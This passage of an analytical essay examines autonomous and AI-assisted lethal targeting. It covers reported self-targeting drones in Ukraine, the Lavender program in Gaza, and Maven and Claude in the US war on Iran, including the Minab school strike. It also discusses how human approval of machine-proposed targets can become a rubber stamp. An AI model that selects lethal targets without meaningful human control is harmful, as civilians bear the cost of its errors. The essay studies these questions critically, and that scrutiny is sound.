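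Two reports from 2026 describe drones that went further and chose their own targets. New Scientist published the first on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). In it, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from two years earlier. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the test involved ten drones near Bakhmut. After reaching the front, the drones switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they would attack any target in a set area.

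The evidence for the deaths is thin. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports Kokhanovskyy as saying that his present company took no part in the test but that he knew of it first-hand. Nobody reported watching the drones kill anyone. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed. Even if the account is accurate, it provides little evidence about compliance,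 since drones that attack everything in an area do not have to tell a soldier from a farmer.

In the second case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. The New York Times reported the case on 24 August in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), citing drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. These sources said people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks.

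Investigators found no antennas on the drones and detected no radio signals from the group of about six that included the fatal one, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). They also found Nvidia minicomputers. Ukrainian officials said the computers' unencrypted contents included terrain images and code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also cites Ukrainian analysis, which found a similar lack of operator links in another Russian drone, the V2U.

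It is thus fairly well established that Russia has flown drones that carry such computers and have no link to a pilot. But the account of what this drone was doing when it crashed comes from officials on one side of the war, and Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the drone's wreckage.

It is also doubtful that a pilot would have saved the three. People had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and local air-defence officials say Russia was aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. A pilot willing to carry out that order might only have steered around the wall. Another might have seen people running and turned away, a possibility the machine removed.

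### Is a person needed at the moment of attack?

Some writers conclude from cases like these that the demand for a human in the loop is misplaced. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never acts out of fear or anger. Decades of psychological research show that real people in combat do none of this reliably. Critics should therefore compare machines with the soldiers who would otherwise do the shooting, and the example of the Vincennes crew supports Heller's argument.

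In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), Cummings proposed moving the human's task earlier, so that people certify a weapon through rigorous testing before anyone uses it. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic, in *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), objects that those who call for human control often don't say what it is for. Safety, responsibility and dignity may each require a different arrangement. If the purpose is safety, an operator belongs in the loop only where they make the attack safer.

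The Tornado case partly supports them. Most of the causes the inquiry listed arose before the crew had their minute to decide. These were the classification criteria, the missing codes, the equipment still in transit and the flight routes. Better preparation would have helped more than a more alert lieutenant. But the case also shows the weakness of relying on certification, because the armed forces knew from exercises that the identification system performed badly and went to war with it anyway. Certification also covers only the conditions the testers thought of, so software that performs well against a barrage of missiles may fail among thousands of friendly aircraft.

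In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, uses his own mistake to argue for human judgement on the spot. During a firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. He accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, but he still opposes letting it decide. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour and context to interpret the scene. Ramos argues that software only matches patterns, and that more data will not enable it to understand what someone intends.

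His own story shows that being there does not guarantee good judgement, and he offers no error rates comparing soldiers and machines in the same streets. His argument is more persuasive when a fighter surrenders or picks up a wounded friend, because whether an attack is lawful then depends on what that person has just done. A test months earlier can cover such behaviour only in general terms.

Ramos also concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. But Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, which shows that altitude is a poor guide. Better guides are how many protected people or friendly objects are nearby, how closely they resemble the target on the sensor, and how quickly a lawful target can become an unlawful one.

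When missiles are about to hit a ship or a base, an operator can add little in the last few seconds. People do more good by keeping friendly aircraft away and deciding when to switch on the automatic mode. The argument for certification also applies to attacks on radars or warships far from civilians, provided that people limit the area and time of the search. The case for having a person judge the target at the moment of attack is strongest when the targets are people on foot or vehicles in towns. The attacker can often wait in these cases because the target is not about to hit anyone. If jamming cuts the link before anyone has judged the target, the drone has to break off the attack, and the attacker loses the chance to strike.

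## Gaza and Iran: people approving targets that a machine proposed

In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, software proposed targets and people approved them. The Patriot crews believed a missile was coming at them, but most of the people approving these targets faced no such threat. If human approval answers the objections to autonomous weapons in any setting, it should in these two.

### What six officers said about Lavender

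On 3 April 2024 +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call, published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a program of that name that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used to mark people for assassination. Abraham based it on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he identified only by initials. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

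According to the officers, Lavender learned from data on known militants which traits they tended to share, such as often changing phones or belonging to a chat group with another militant. It then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes. One officer objected that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the program more likely to mark people like them.

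Army intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that about 10% were wrong, according to the sources cited by Ynet, and the army then approved wide use of the program. The people it marked wrongly had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. Some had the same name as a militant or had taken over a militant's old phone. The 10% error rate doesn't count relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed a correctly identified man at home.

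The "20 seconds" is one officer's estimate of how long he or she normally spent on each target before authorising a bombing. The officer mainly used that time to check that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings, and a recording of the person's voice was enough for this. The army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence, and the same source said the human was often a "rubber stamp". These claims concern the early stages of the war and mostly men the program had marked as junior militants.

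### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejected this account. Its statement, which appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), makes these points:

- Some of the claims are baseless, and others misunderstand IDF directives and international law.
- Hamas places fighters and equipment among civilians, uses civilians as human shields and fights from hospitals, schools and mosques.
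- The IDF has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and it is not a list of people whom the IDF may attack.
- Analysts must make "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's further restrictions.
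- Members of an organised armed group, and people who take a direct part in hostilities, are lawful targets.
- Commanders assess the military advantage and the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, using what they know beforehand. They do not attack if the harm would be excessive.
- The IDF chooses munitions with civilians in mind. Most are precision-guided, unguided bombs are standard in developed armed forces, and aircraft computers help pilots drop them accurately.
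- The IDF investigates exceptional incidents, and it rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Much of this describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be true. But the two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. The officers have some support from footage of a 2023 lecture, which +972 Magazine also obtained. In it, the head of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, though he added that people make the decisions.

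Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so using them risked violating the rule of distinction. This finding supports the worry about the program's output but doesn't show how long officers spent checking it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

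### How many errors a check removes

The effect of such a check is easy to work out under simple assumptions. The following is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Gaza. Suppose that a share *e* of the names on a list are wrong, and that reviewers reject a share *d* of the wrong names and none of the correct ones. The share of wrong names among those they approve is then

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}$$

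For a list of 37,000 names with *e* = 10%, there are 3,700 wrong names to find:

| | Reviewers catch 20% of wrong names | Reviewers catch 90% of wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names rejected | 740 | 3,330 |
| Wrong names approved | 2,960 | 370 |
| Wrong share of approved names | about 8.2% | about 1.1% |

A check that only confirms that the target is male cannot catch a man who was wrongly marked. If 20% of the people wrongly marked were women, the check would catch those errors but miss all 2,960 misidentified men.

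Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. A hundred analysts working ten-hour days could finish the longer review in just over six days. The war lasted many months, so a more careful review was feasible, at least in working hours.

Ten minutes would help only if the reviewers had independent information to check the name against. A reviewer who spends ten minutes rereading the data that caused the software's mistake will probably make the same mistake. In one case from the US war against Iran, the underlying record was wrong.

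### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. With its help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

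Accounts differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder reported in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that Claude, the model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

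Critics of the war often claim more than has been reported. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson wrote that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. He links to a 20 March Reuters report about a Pentagon memo that adopted Maven as a core system. The war was then three weeks old and, by O'Connor's count, had probably not reached 13,000 targets, so the 13,500 figure seems to come from another source. Even if "almost all" is right, "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

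The strike that drew the most attention hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Two US cruise missiles hit the school on the first day, according to a UN fact-finding mission cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children.

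By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, and news organisations were reporting that old data was the likely reason. The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Officials told The New York Times that the error looked like a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody corrected the database entry. US doctrine also provides for *target vetting*, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear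 whether it vetted them.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform showed alerts that old intelligence needed to be verified again, and that senior officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If that is right, the software flagged the weakness in the data, and people overrode it to save time.

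Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary of the investigation, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier wars, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

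The accounts are compatible if an old record misled the software and the staff then trusted the result. But they rest largely on anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published the evidence that could confirm them. According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first draft of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since. The findings were still secret on 26 November, when Newsweek published O'Connor's article.

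### Who answers for an approved mistake

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame for a machine that he or she barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. Years of automated flying had prepared them badly for that situation, but much of the blame fell on them.

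The officer who has 20 seconds for each name is in much the same position. The officer did not choose Lavender's training data, its threshold or the pace of work, but gave the approval that an investigator would find in the records. In such a case, human approval makes accountability worse because it draws attention away from the people who designed the procedure.

The law also holds commanders and states responsible. The duty of precaution binds a commander who approves a 20-second check. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. A state owes reparation for violations by its forces, whatever any individual intended. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible for the Minab strike. She groups it with the 2015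 US attack on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified people in Afghanistan, which killed ten civilians.

This reply is right about where responsibility lies, but it's weaker on criminal punishment. A commander can be held responsible for a subordinate's war crime only if the subordinate committed one, and a reviewer who honestly mistook a school for a naval building may not have. The UN mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. Anyone who bypassed the reported warnings can hardly claim that nobody could have known, but lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for a conviction.

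The law professors can show that commanders are answerable in principle, but someone still has to hold them responsible, and so far the public has no official account of who decided what. In July 2026 Senator Kaine's office (2026) published a letter asking the defence secretary why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed.

### What approval does for dignity

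The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue for keeping human discretion even if machines come to follow the rules of war better than people do. The law of war generally permits a soldier to kill an enemy fighter who is asleep, or who is bathing in a river with his rifle out of reach. Some soldiers hold fire anyway, out of pity or because the death would serve no purpose. A machine built to apply the law would shoot whenever the law allowed it, so replacing soldiers with such machines could remove a restraint that the law does not require.

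Discretion can also make things worse, because some people kill when the law forbids it. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is therefore best read as a reason to let people refuse lawful attacks, rather than to let them order attacks that a machine would reject. Reviewers could then prevent attacks but not add any. But they could show mercy only if they had time to hesitate and knew more about the target than that he was male.

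The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that this discretion would last. She argues that working with such systems erodes operators' moral judgement, because the software presents people as data to process, and its speed and apparent authority make hesitation look inefficient. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), she and Neil Renic compare this with earlier forms of systematic killing, in which routine made it easier to treat victims as objects.

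An Israeli officer who had used Lavender told the Guardian that they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly", the officer said, adding that this made it easier. The remark supports both Schwarz and her opponents, because coldness may prevent revenge but may also remove reluctance. One officer's remark is weak evidence for either effect, and infantry soldiers with rifles also become numb to killing. Still, Schwarz's argument gives armed forces a reason to limit how many targets one person approves in a shift.

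### The best case for these tools

Targeting without AI is error-prone enough that software could easily improve on it. At Minab, the mistaken entry was already years old when the war began, and the people who reviewed the building missed what an analyst had noticed. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare a target list with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a human. Such a program might have saved the school. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

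RUSI, a British defence think tank, also accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, although it judges that Israel used the tools in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. The software has since had two years to improve. A program that is less accurate than an analyst can still help if it catches mistakes the analyst misses, provided that the analyst keeps checking.

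Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that this harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that merely copies current practice can repeat this error faster. He thinks armed forces rarely get tools for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. He wants them to assess the results of each operation, since otherwise they cannot know whether the software makes things better or worse.

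Armed forces could also test their reviewers. Airport security services add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, an armed force could put known schools and clinics into a practice target list and count how many its reviewers reject. This would measure *d* before anyone relied on the reviewers' approval in a war.
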